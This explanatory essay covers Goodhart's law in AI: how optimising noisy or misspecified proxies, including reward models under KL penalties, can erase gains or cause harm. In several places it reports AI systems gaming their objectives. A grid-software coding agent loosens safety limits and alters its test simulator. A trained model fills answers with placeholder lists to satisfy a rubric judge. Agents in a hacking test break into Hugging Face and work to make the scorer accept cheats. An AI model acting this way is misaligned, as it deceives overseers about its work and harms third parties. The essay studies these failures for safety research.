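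This result only partly answers Neth, who asked about proxies simpler than true utility. It confirms that listing every attribute is not enough. But the proof uses a proxy tailored to the shape of the feasible region so that it peaks at a chosen bad point, and that proxy may be far more complicated than true utility.

Simple proxies can do well. If the designers use x + y when true utility is 3x + y, the robot ends with both attributes at 3.32 and a true utility of 13.29, which is 95 per cent of the best possible. A weighted sum would lead the robot to the worst point on the frontier only if the designers gave beauty at least 19 times the weight of happiness, when it should have a third of the weight.

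A general bound also holds when the true utility and the proxy are both weighted sums of attributes that cannot be negative. If the true weight divided by the proxy's weight lies between m and M for every attribute, maximising the proxy achieves at least m/M of the best true utility. This is because the chosen state's true utility is at least m times its proxy score, its proxy score is at least that of the truly best state, and the best state's proxy score is at least 1/M times its true utility. Here m/M is one third.

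The bound no longer holds if people need the attributes together. Suppose food and water matter mostly through whichever is scarcer, so that true utility is the smaller of the two amounts plus a hundredth of their sum. The budget is 10, food costs 1 per unit and water costs 1.01. A robot that maximises food plus water buys 10 units of food and no water, which gives a true utility of 0.1. An even split would give 5.07. Although the proxy includes both attributes, maximising it yields only 2 per cent of the attainable utility.

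### Holding things fixed and correcting the proxy

The first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two proposed remedies is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. The proxy can then be true utility with those attributes held at their present levels, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. If happiness and beauty both start at 3 and beauty must stay there, the robot raises happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, just short of the best possible 6.64.

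This works less well if the world changes by itself. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. It is also hard to tell a robot to leave many things alone when nobody has managed to list them.

The second remedy lets people replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient and lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to increase one that the proxy includes.

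An attribute's sensitivity is the utility it adds per unit of resources. If the proxy always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small steps by an efficient robot increase utility. For example, when happiness is 1 and beauty is 4, happiness adds eight times as much utility for the same resources, so the proxy should count happiness. As happiness grows, its advantage shrinks. People must change the proxy or stop the robot before the advantage is gone, and the robot must move slowly enough for them to do so.

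Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy includes both the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes at each step, and everything else stays fixed, the process converges to the best state.

Neth and the NeurIPS reviewer who gave the tree example both object that working out sensitivities requires knowing true utility, and people who knew that would not need a proxy. Neth prefers a more modest plan he calls "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and try to build a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. It does not guarantee any improvement, and he concedes that the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. It also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off.

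A decline can also do a lot of harm before anyone notices it. Between k = 16 and k = 20, the junction agent's expected true utility falls by less than 0.002. An observer who looked only at average utility would need about 22,000 decisions at each level of pressure before the drop reached two standard errors. By then the agent would have crashed the trains about 260 times at k = 20 alone. Railway operators count crashes directly and would stop the agent much sooner, but operators of a recommendation system have no such obvious event to count.

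### How likely is a catastrophic proxy?

An existence theorem can show that a test fails to exclude a proxy without showing that training tends to produce it. Cross and colleagues do not regard their thin-spike proxy as particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model does not include.

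The probability of a catastrophic proxy depends heavily on that distribution. Suppose exactly one of the four scores at the junction is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The crash then gets the top score with a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 per cent, and aa keeps it with a probability of 75 per cent, so a catastrophic proxy exists but is fairly unlikely.

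Errors of the same kind are much more dangerous in a larger yard. Suppose that in the yard with 20 switches, no setting is worth more than 0.9 and the proxy is wrong about one setting in 10,000, chosen at random. About 105 scores are then wrong, and the chance that none of them exceeds 0.9 is about one in 64,000. The top score therefore almost certainly belongs to a setting the proxy is wrong about. Because the errors are unrelated to true utility, that setting is in effect picked at random, so it probably does what most settings in the yard do, whether that is delaying trains or causing collisions.

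Real errors are unlikely to be this haphazard. A learned proxy that misjudges one setting will often misjudge similar ones, and many of its errors will be small. *Formalizing the fragility of values* acknowledges that small changes usually have small effects, for instance when values are represented by a smooth bowl-shaped loss. But it suggests that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximations an AI system would actually end up with would be catastrophic under plausible optimisation, and that a non-trivial fraction would turn out well. This is a considered guess rather than a result, and "non-trivial" could cover a wide range of fractions.

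Evidence about which mistakes designers make would be more useful than another existence proof. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a plausible mistake: rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. In its example, reaching the goal gives a large reward M but commits the agent to a long wait in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each move spent at the intermediate step, the agent receives more reward on average by staying there forever. With M = 100 and a wait of about 1,000 moves, the agent averages about 0.1 per move if it pursues the goal and 5 if it stays. The error is small and specific, and designers who confuse means with ends would naturally make it.

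The training objective also affects which failures are possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers systems that learn to pursue a proxy because it correlated with the intended goal during training. Training that maximises average value but stops slightly short of the optimum permits such a policy, while training that minimises the largest expected regret rules it out. Suppose the proxy and the goal diverge in one training case in a thousand, and a policy that follows the proxy loses 0.9 there. Its average is only 0.0009 below the best, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may well accept it, even though its worst-case regret is 0.9.

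## Does more pressure on a noisy proxy only stop helping, or does it do harm?

In the yard with 20 switches, an optimiser in effect picks a setting at random, because the proxy's errors are unrelated to true utility. Whether such errors have this effect depends on how often very large ones occur.

Suppose that the proxy score S of an outcome is its true utility V plus an error X:

S = V + X.

A simple way to apply pressure is to draw outcomes from the starting distribution and keep only those that score at least t on the proxy. Raising t raises the pressure, and the question is how this changes the expected true utility of the outcomes that remain.

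An error X is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(a·x) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every a > 0. For example, if the chance of exceeding x follows a power law proportional to 1/x³, one in eight errors above 5 is also above 10. Normal errors are light-tailed. With a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ errors above 5 is also above 10.

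### Two proxies with the same correlation

In the table, true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors in the two proxies are independent of true utility and have mean 0 and variance 3, so each proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true utility. One error is normally distributed, and the other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

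| Required proxy score t | Expected true utility, normal error | Expected true utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.03 |

With the normal error, expected true utility keeps rising with the required score and settles at about a quarter of it. With the heavy-tailed error, expected true utility is higher at first, because most of the errors are smaller, but the gains disappear beyond a required score of about 2 or 3.

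When true utility V is standard normal and independent of the error, the expected true utility of outcomes scoring above t equals the density of scores at t divided by the share of scores above t. This ratio is the rate at which raising t slightly would eliminate those outcomes. It grows roughly as t/4 with the normal error but shrinks roughly as 3/t with the heavy-tailed error. In the heavy-tailed case, raising an already high t therefore eliminates only a small share of the remaining outcomes, and their expected true utility falls towards zero, the average before any selection.

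*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results, assuming that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- Expected true utility returns to its starting average if the error is subexponential and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility. "Subexponential" means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level, so a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error. "Sufficiently heavier" means that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.
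- Expected true utility rises without limit if true utility has no upper bound and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors.

Exponential errors fall between these conditions because the second ratio is constant for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, for a true utility spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 0.1, selection raises expected true utility from 0.5 to 0.90, but no further. Once the threshold t exceeds 1, raising it reduces every outcome's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of outcomes that pass stays the same.

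### Useless, harmful or benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential case a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless. They test the correlation between proxy and true utility among the top-scoring outcomes. The law is weak if this correlation goes to zero, and strong if it becomes negative and more pressure does harm. They prove that the strong form occurs when the error follows a power law and true utility either is bounded or follows a power law with a sufficiently thinner tail than the error's.

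Suppose true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (0.05/x)³ for any x above 0.05. The correlation between proxy and true utility is then 0.99. If we select only options whose proxy score exceeds t, their expected true utility first rises from 0.5 to about 0.96 as t increases, then falls. For t above 1.05 it equals t/(2t − 1), which is 0.75 at t = 1.5 and 0.53 at t = 10, and tends to 0.5 as t grows.

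When utility and error are both normal, the correlation between proxy and true utility among top scores goes to zero, but expected true utility keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this case benign and reserves "strong" for cases in which optimising the proxy drives true utility to its minimum. These labels are more informative than the correlation because they describe what happens to true utility.

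In the power-law example, optimisation does harm only relative to the peak, since expected true utility never falls below its starting value of 0.5. Selecting on the proxy cannot lower expected true utility whenever the error is independent of true utility. An outcome with true utility v passes if its error is at least t − v, so a better outcome is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

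Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a return to the starting average, so the term means that the gains from optimisation disappear. Expected true utility need not fall below baseline value, its level with no agent deployed. If the starting distribution describes the dispatchers' habits, a full return to it leaves the railway no better or worse off than with no agent. If it describes an untrained agent that picks settings at random and crashes the trains one time in four, returning to it would be a disaster, but the agent would have been just as dangerous before anyone optimised it.

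### When the error depends on true utility

A proxy's error is rarely independent of true utility. In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy fails in the unusual conditions that strong optimisation produces. At the junction, the proxy's only error is at the worst setting. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

Dependence between true utility and error is not harmful by itself. If the two are jointly normal, expected true utility under selection grows in proportion to t, and the slope has the same sign as the initial correlation between proxy and true utility. A positively correlated proxy therefore keeps helping under any amount of pressure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* derives the formula for cases in which true utility varies more than the error, a condition that guarantees a positive slope.

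Outside that case, the result depends on which outcomes have the large errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is standard normal and the proxy is exact except for outcomes worth between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. If this error applied to every outcome, expected true utility would rise without limit. Because it applies only between −1 and 1, a very high score almost always comes from a large error on an outcome in that range, and expected true utility stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the limit is actually 1, because outcomes near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score and so make up almost all of the outcomes with very high scores. With either limit, making the proxy more accurate on extreme outcomes makes the result of optimising it worse.

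A small change to this example makes strong pressure much worse than none. If the errors apply to outcomes worth between −2 and −1 instead, the proxy initially has a correlation of 0.80 with true utility, and its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. The expected true utility of the remaining outcomes starts at 0 and rises to 1.57 at t = 2, then falls to 0.53 at t = 3 and about −1.3 at t = 5, and eventually tends to −1.

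El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that expected true utility can fall without limit as pressure on the proxy rises. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true utility, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* has an example in which the error tends to be large when true utility is near its minimum of 0. Expected true utility falls from 1 towards 0 as pressure rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if we also know something about how the error relates to true utility.

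El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system whose proxy underestimates how quickly users become hooked on what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy's correlation with users' real satisfaction was 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, against 56,539 for the best candidate. This regret is enormous, but we can't tell from these two scores whether the chosen candidate was worse than a typical one.

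### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers penalise KL divergence in the hope of keeping a language model where the proxy's errors are small. This works well when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. The exact solution under such a penalty is the Boltzmann optimiser, which shifts true utility by the same amount as it would with a perfect proxy, because e^(k·S) = e^(k·V) · e^(k·X). The error only increases the KL divergence needed for that shift. In the normal example from the table, a pressure of k raises expected true utility to k at a KL divergence of 2k², compared with k²/2 for a perfect proxy.

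Heavy tails defeat the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. Such a policy behaves as before except that, with probability c/t, it produces an outcome that scores above t. These outcomes add about c or more to the expected score. The KL divergence is roughly

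(c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(S > t)].

Because P(S > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the whole expression tends to 0.

Suppose that proxy scores follow the same Student distribution as the heavy-tailed error. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme outcome one time in 100. Its expected score rises from 0 to about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it produces an extreme outcome one time in 100,000. The expected score is the same, but the KL divergence drops to 0.0003. If the scores were normal with the same variance, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the expected score by at most 0.95.

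If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one must have nearly the same expected true utility. A developer who looked only at the proxy score and the KL divergence would see a very large improvement from a tiny change in behaviour, even though the model would be hardly more useful than before.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would grow during training, which might also increase true utility. They think the gains would likely be lost if developers hold KL divergence near a fixed target. Once the expected score is large, the way to raise it further with the least KL divergence is to make rare errors more extreme and let ordinary answers get worse.

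A bounded reward rules out the construction but can introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores given by two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text a language model processes), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

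Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best ones had only modest scores and were astronomically unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model but would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This is decent evidence that the easy exploit described in the theorem was not available for these two models, but it does not show that optimising them was safe. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on true utility.

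### When a small KL divergence guarantees safety

If losses are bounded, a limit on KL divergence gives a guarantee that holds for every proxy, whatever its errors. Let L be the true loss, which lies between 0 and B, and let D be the KL divergence of a policy π from a starting distribution p. Pinsker's inequality states that the probabilities π and p assign to any event differ by at most √(D/2). It follows that expected loss cannot change by more than B times that amount:

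|E_π[L] − E_p[L]| ≤ B · √(D/2).

As D approaches 0, expected loss approaches its starting level. At the junction, where B is 0.9, the inequality implies that D must be at least 0.56 for expected true utility to fall from the dispatchers' 0.7746 to a floor of 0.3. This bound is quite loose, since an exact calculation shows that any policy with a KL divergence below about 2.5 stays above the floor, even one designed to do harm.

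This guarantee is uninformative once D reaches 2, because √(D/2) is then at least 1. Under the usual formula for best-of-n sampling, D = log n − (n − 1)/n, this happens at about n = 19, and experiments often use much larger n.

A bound on KL divergence also limits the absolute change in loss, which can be a large multiple of a small starting risk. A KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the dispatchers' crash rate from 1 to about 12 per thousand decisions. Other measures of distance protect better against such increases.

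The third difficulty is that losses may have no upper limit. If losses are heavy-tailed under the starting distribution, the construction of Kwa and colleagues also applies to losses, so a policy with a tiny KL divergence D can have an arbitrarily large expected loss. If true utility is normal with standard deviation σ, its expected value can fall by at most σ · √(2D), which still tends to 0 as D does.

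### Below the peak or below the start?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton produced the standard over-optimisation curves in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxies on its preferences, and optimised policies against those proxies. The gold score first rose with the square root of KL divergence, then levelled off or declined, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

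This decline is puzzling if reward models have light tails, because light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depended on true utility, so that outputs with large errors also tended to have features that the gold model scored poorly. They allow that the reward models in the original experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

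True utility can fall from its peak and still be far above where it started. The simplest curve with the right shape is a·√D − b·D, where D is the KL divergence from the original policy and a and b are positive constants. This curve returns to its starting level only at four times the KL divergence of the peak, so an experiment could show a clear decline and end well before the policy became worse than the original.

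Aouad and colleagues measure gains from the starting policy, which allows that comparison, but they focus on the height of the peak. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. On 128 new prompts, they applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless preferences, this formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in peak gains. More data raises the peak, but slowly, and the formula does not describe how far performance falls after it.

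Their theory suggests that over-optimisation is avoidable in principle. They assume normal rewards and prove that no policy can gain more than σ · √(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When D exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit. They show that a policy can come close to the limit by using a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data. A policy's expected proxy score then equals its expected true reward, so optimising the proxy cannot make the policy worse on average. Real reward models lack this property, at least for the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

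Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed true performance during reinforcement learning. They trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. For the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Subject | Peak score from the stronger judge | Later score |
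|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% (average over steps 400–600) |
| Science | 67.5% | about 46% (step 600) |

On the medical questions, the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's fell. A fixed bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but had little content.

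Yang and colleagues compare the later scores with the peak, not with the score before training, so the science result shows a loss of about a third of peak performance but does not show that the policy became worse than it was at the start. They reduced the loss by leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the science score fell by 16.4 percentage points instead of 21.5. They ran each condition only once, and the stronger judge is itself a proxy for answer quality.

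The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats a claim that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n sampling. But with independent normal errors and a normal true utility, best-of-n sampling keeps improving as n grows.

None of these experiments measures harm to people outside the task, which a score may leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The score they were pursuing took no account of the damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on three investigators' work at OpenAI to find out why the agents did this. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive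 was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title as the METR report, describes a long, coordinated effort by the agents to make the scorer accept cheats.

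## How much must a designer specify, or how far must capability be limited?

Designers can try to avoid catastrophe by putting more of what they want into the proxy, or by limiting how hard the agent pursues a poor one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, studies both remedies. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not define a probability distribution over proxies. Marklund and colleagues start from a distribution over what the designer might want, so they can ask how much a proxy must reveal about those wishes for an agent that maximises it to do acceptably well on average.

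Their results concern objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist. The theory doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, which they call deontological, such as a reward for doing what a person would have done. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but this also means the designer can't foresee what methods the system will use.

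In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be harmless because nobody would accept its changes to the code. Engineers could patch the objective once they had seen this trick, but the researchers think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

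### Reference values and information

The agent in their model knows the environment, meaning the probability with which each policy leads to each outcome. It chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Three quantities in the theory are already familiar: contemporary value V₀, the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy (one that carries no information about the environment or the true reward); primordial value V̄, the best from maximising an uninformed proxy, with standard deviation σ̄; and the safety threshold V†, anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀. (Marklund and colleagues later replaced primordial value with orthogonal value.) Two more are new:

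- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. A is the largest attainability of any outcome.
- The mutual information, I, is the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about true reward. A designer who conveys preferences in a message of fixed length must send at least I bits.

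Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and knowing which outcome distributions are attainable reveals nothing about true reward. If the agent's expected true reward is then at least V†, the proxy must satisfy

I ≥ (1/A) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. The KL divergence between two coins, in bits, is

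KL(Bern(v) ‖ Bern(w)) = v · log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)).

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a proxy can contain plenty of information about true reward and still give the highest score to a disaster.

### Why the bound holds

The proof is easiest to follow when each outcome is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. Suppose each is good with a small probability ε, independently of the others. An agent with an uninformative proxy then reaches a good outcome with probability ε, so primordial value is ε.

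If an agent can bring about any outcome, the designer only has to name a good one. Marklund and colleagues calculate that picking at random among the good outcomes conveys about log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the fraction of outcomes that are good. At a large railway yard where one setting in 1,024 is good, that is 10 bits. A designer who is content with a good result half the time can send fewer bits, and the KL formula gives the minimum.

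Suppose no outcome is attainable with an average probability above 1/T. The designer then needs a list of alternatives, because the agent will often be unable to reach the first choice.

1. Replace each proxy score by the best estimate of true reward that the proxy allows. This adds no information and cannot lower performance. Rank the outcomes by these estimates, and let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the probabilities that the first, second and third outcomes in the ranking are good.
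2. Averaged over environments, the agent ends at any given place in the ranking with probability at most 1/T. At best it divides its chances equally among the first T places, so its performance is at most the average of h₁ to h_T.
3. If performance is at least V†, that average must therefore be at least V†.
4. An uninformative ranking would put a good outcome in each place with probability ε. Raising this probability to h₁ in the first place takes at least KL(Bern(h₁) ‖ Bern(ε)) bits, and likewise for the other places. Because rewards are independent, a bit spent on one place does no work at another, and the costs add up.
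5. KL divergence is convex, so for a given average the total cost is lowest when all T probabilities are equal. The total is then at least T · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(ε)), which is the bound with A = 1/T.

The general theorem has V̄ + σ̄/2 in place of ε because rewards may be fractional or negative. The full proof uses the positive part of the reward, whose mean under an uninformative proxy is at most that sum.

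### From a third of a megabyte to hundreds of terabytes

With a threshold of 0.5 and a second argument of 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits, so the size of the whole bound depends on attainability. The table also covers far smaller second arguments, which represent worlds where an unrelated goal almost never leads to a good outcome.

| V̄ + σ̄/2 | KL factor | A = one in a million | A = one in a billion | A = one in 10¹⁵ |
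|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes | 290 terabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1,100 terabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 18.9 bits | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes | 2,400 terabytes |

The requirement grows only about eightfold when good outcomes become ten billion times rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of their rarity, but it grows a billionfold when outcomes become a billion times harder to attain. The first row runs from 2.3 million bits, which a designer answering one yes-or-no question a second could supply in 27 days, to 290 terabytes, which would take 74 million years.

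Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures. They suggest that one outcome for a coding agent, meaning a whole future of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. But the KL factor measures how rare good outcomes are, and identifying a good outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it in full. Suppose a log runs to a terabyte, and the outcome is good if 1,000 independent yes-or-no matters in it all go right, each with even odds. Identifying a good outcome then takes 1,000 bits. It would take a terabyte only if good outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They might be that rare among all possible strings of characters, most of which are gibberish, but a designer probably wouldn't need to specify what a log file looks like for a coding agent.

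### Fifty coin tosses

Attainability depends on how finely one describes outcomes. Suppose the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, so A = 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits. Now suppose the description of each outcome also includes the results of 50 fair coin tosses that the agent cannot influence. The attainability of any exact outcome falls to 2⁻⁵⁰, slightly below one in 10¹⁵. If true reward still varies independently from one description to the next, the bound rises to about 330 terabytes.

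Few designers care how the coins land. If true reward ignores the tosses, outcomes that differ only in their tosses have the same reward, so rewards are no longer independent and Theorem 1 does not apply. The designer then has to supply the same information as before. The independence assumption turns low attainability into a huge requirement by treating every irrelevant detail as something on which the designer has a separate opinion.

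Marklund and colleagues recognise that assuming independent rewards rules out learning about one outcome from another, and Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards in different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but A is now the largest attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the highest average probability with which the agent can end up somewhere in the group. In the coin-toss example, each group contains all 2⁵⁰ versions of an outcome, so its attainability is 1 and the bound returns to 2.3 bits.

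They nevertheless argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help much. They consider the case where each policy leads to one certain outcome, and assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to attain than any of its members, so a factor in the billions stays in the billions. This assumption is reasonable for some groups. For example, a drug that is chemically impossible is impossible in every colour of pill. The assumption fails for the coin tosses, where each environment permits only one sequence of heads and tails but always permits some member of every group. Much of a coding agent's future, such as the exact wording of users' requests or the timestamps on log entries, resembles the tosses. For these details, the low attainability of one exact future is a poor guide to how much the designer must specify.

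Theorem 2 also leaves out rules that apply across groups. If each of the 20 switches in the railway yard has one position that the designer prefers, and true utility is the share of switches in their preferred positions, then 20 bits specify the designer's preferences over all 1,048,576 settings. No grouping describes this case, because neighbouring settings have different but related values. If the preferences were independent, each setting would need a separate entry.

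Human preferences presumably lie between these extremes. People want to go on breathing in nearly every possible future, and a designer can specify that in one sentence. But a rule that fits ordinary cases may fail in the unusual ones that strong optimisation finds, and the designer then has to supply the exceptions. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. That claim depends on how much structure human preferences have, which their theorems assume rather than measure.

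### When the designer may look first

Both theorems also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The factor 1/A comes from this restriction, because the designer has to provide for every environment the agent might be in. If the agent instead first lists the outcomes it can attain, and the designer can tell good from bad, the designer can reply with the position of the first good outcome. When one in 100 of the listed outcomes is good, this reply takes about 8 bits on average, even if attainability is one in 10¹⁵.

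Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation. They expect an agent to do better if the designer can give feedback while watching it act, if it can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or if it can learn from the environment what the designer wants. The first two options work only if the agent describes outcomes honestly and people can recognise a bad outcome from its description. In the electricity example, the agent had altered the simulator that such a description would rely on.

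The third option is interesting because the model already contains evidence about people's preferences. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the set of attainable outcome distributions gives no information about true reward. Doing nothing can therefore beat pursuing an unrelated goal only if the link between actions and outcomes is informative. It is informative because people have made the present world fairly good and inaction preserves it. The agent has this evidence, since it knows exactly where inaction leads, but does not use it because the designer fixed its proxy in advance and the proxy depends only on outcomes.

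### Goldilocks' Law

If the designer can supply only a little information, the remaining option is to limit the agent. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from P₀, the uniform distribution over all the policies that tie for contemporary value. The agent maximises

λ · (expected proxy score) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P is its distribution over policies and λ is the optimisation pressure. This is the Boltzmann optimiser applied to whole policies. The theorem requires a positive probability that some of the tied policies turn out better than others. Then for any limit on information, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some pressure λ above zero with which the agent beats contemporary value.

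The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple c of true reward plus independent normal noise. Shrinking c makes the information arbitrarily small. As pressure rises from zero under the Boltzmann optimiser, expected true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the starting distribution. With this proxy, the average covariance is c times the average variance of true reward among the tied policies. This is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure raises expected true reward.

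At the original junction, the same covariance under the dispatchers' probabilities is about 0.032, which is why light pressure helped there. If the agent starts by choosing among the four settings at random, the covariance is −0.01, and even light pressure lowers expected true utility, from 0.5 to 0.486 at k = 1. Theorem 3 guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be suitable.

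The guaranteed improvement may also be tiny. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is truly worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the proxy carries 0.01 bits of information about which is better. Then no use of the proxy can raise expected true reward from 0.5 to more than about 0.512. If one policy, such as doing nothing, is the only best uninformed policy, P₀ puts all its probability on it. The agent then follows that policy at every λ, and the condition of the theorem fails. Marklund and colleagues have more symmetrical cases in mind, where every untrained policy is about equally useless. In those cases, raising λ far enough returns the agent to unrestricted pursuit of the proxy.

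Theorem 3 does not give the right λ, or any way to calculate it from what the designer knows.

### Can the stopping point be found beforehand?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. They rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work and its successor, in which the effect of strong optimisation depends on how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of the true goal. Human preferences, they say, are vague and depend on context, so nobody can write the true goal as a mathematical function. Without that function, nobody can write down the error either, so its tail is unknown.

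They add that a perfect proxy would not solve the problem, because training leaves three further errors: the model cannot represent every function, it learns from limited data, and the search for the best parameters ends before finding them. The trained system therefore does not exactly maximise the objective its developers gave it, and the objective it pursues instead can have its own tails. They propose limiting optimisation for general-purpose AI, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

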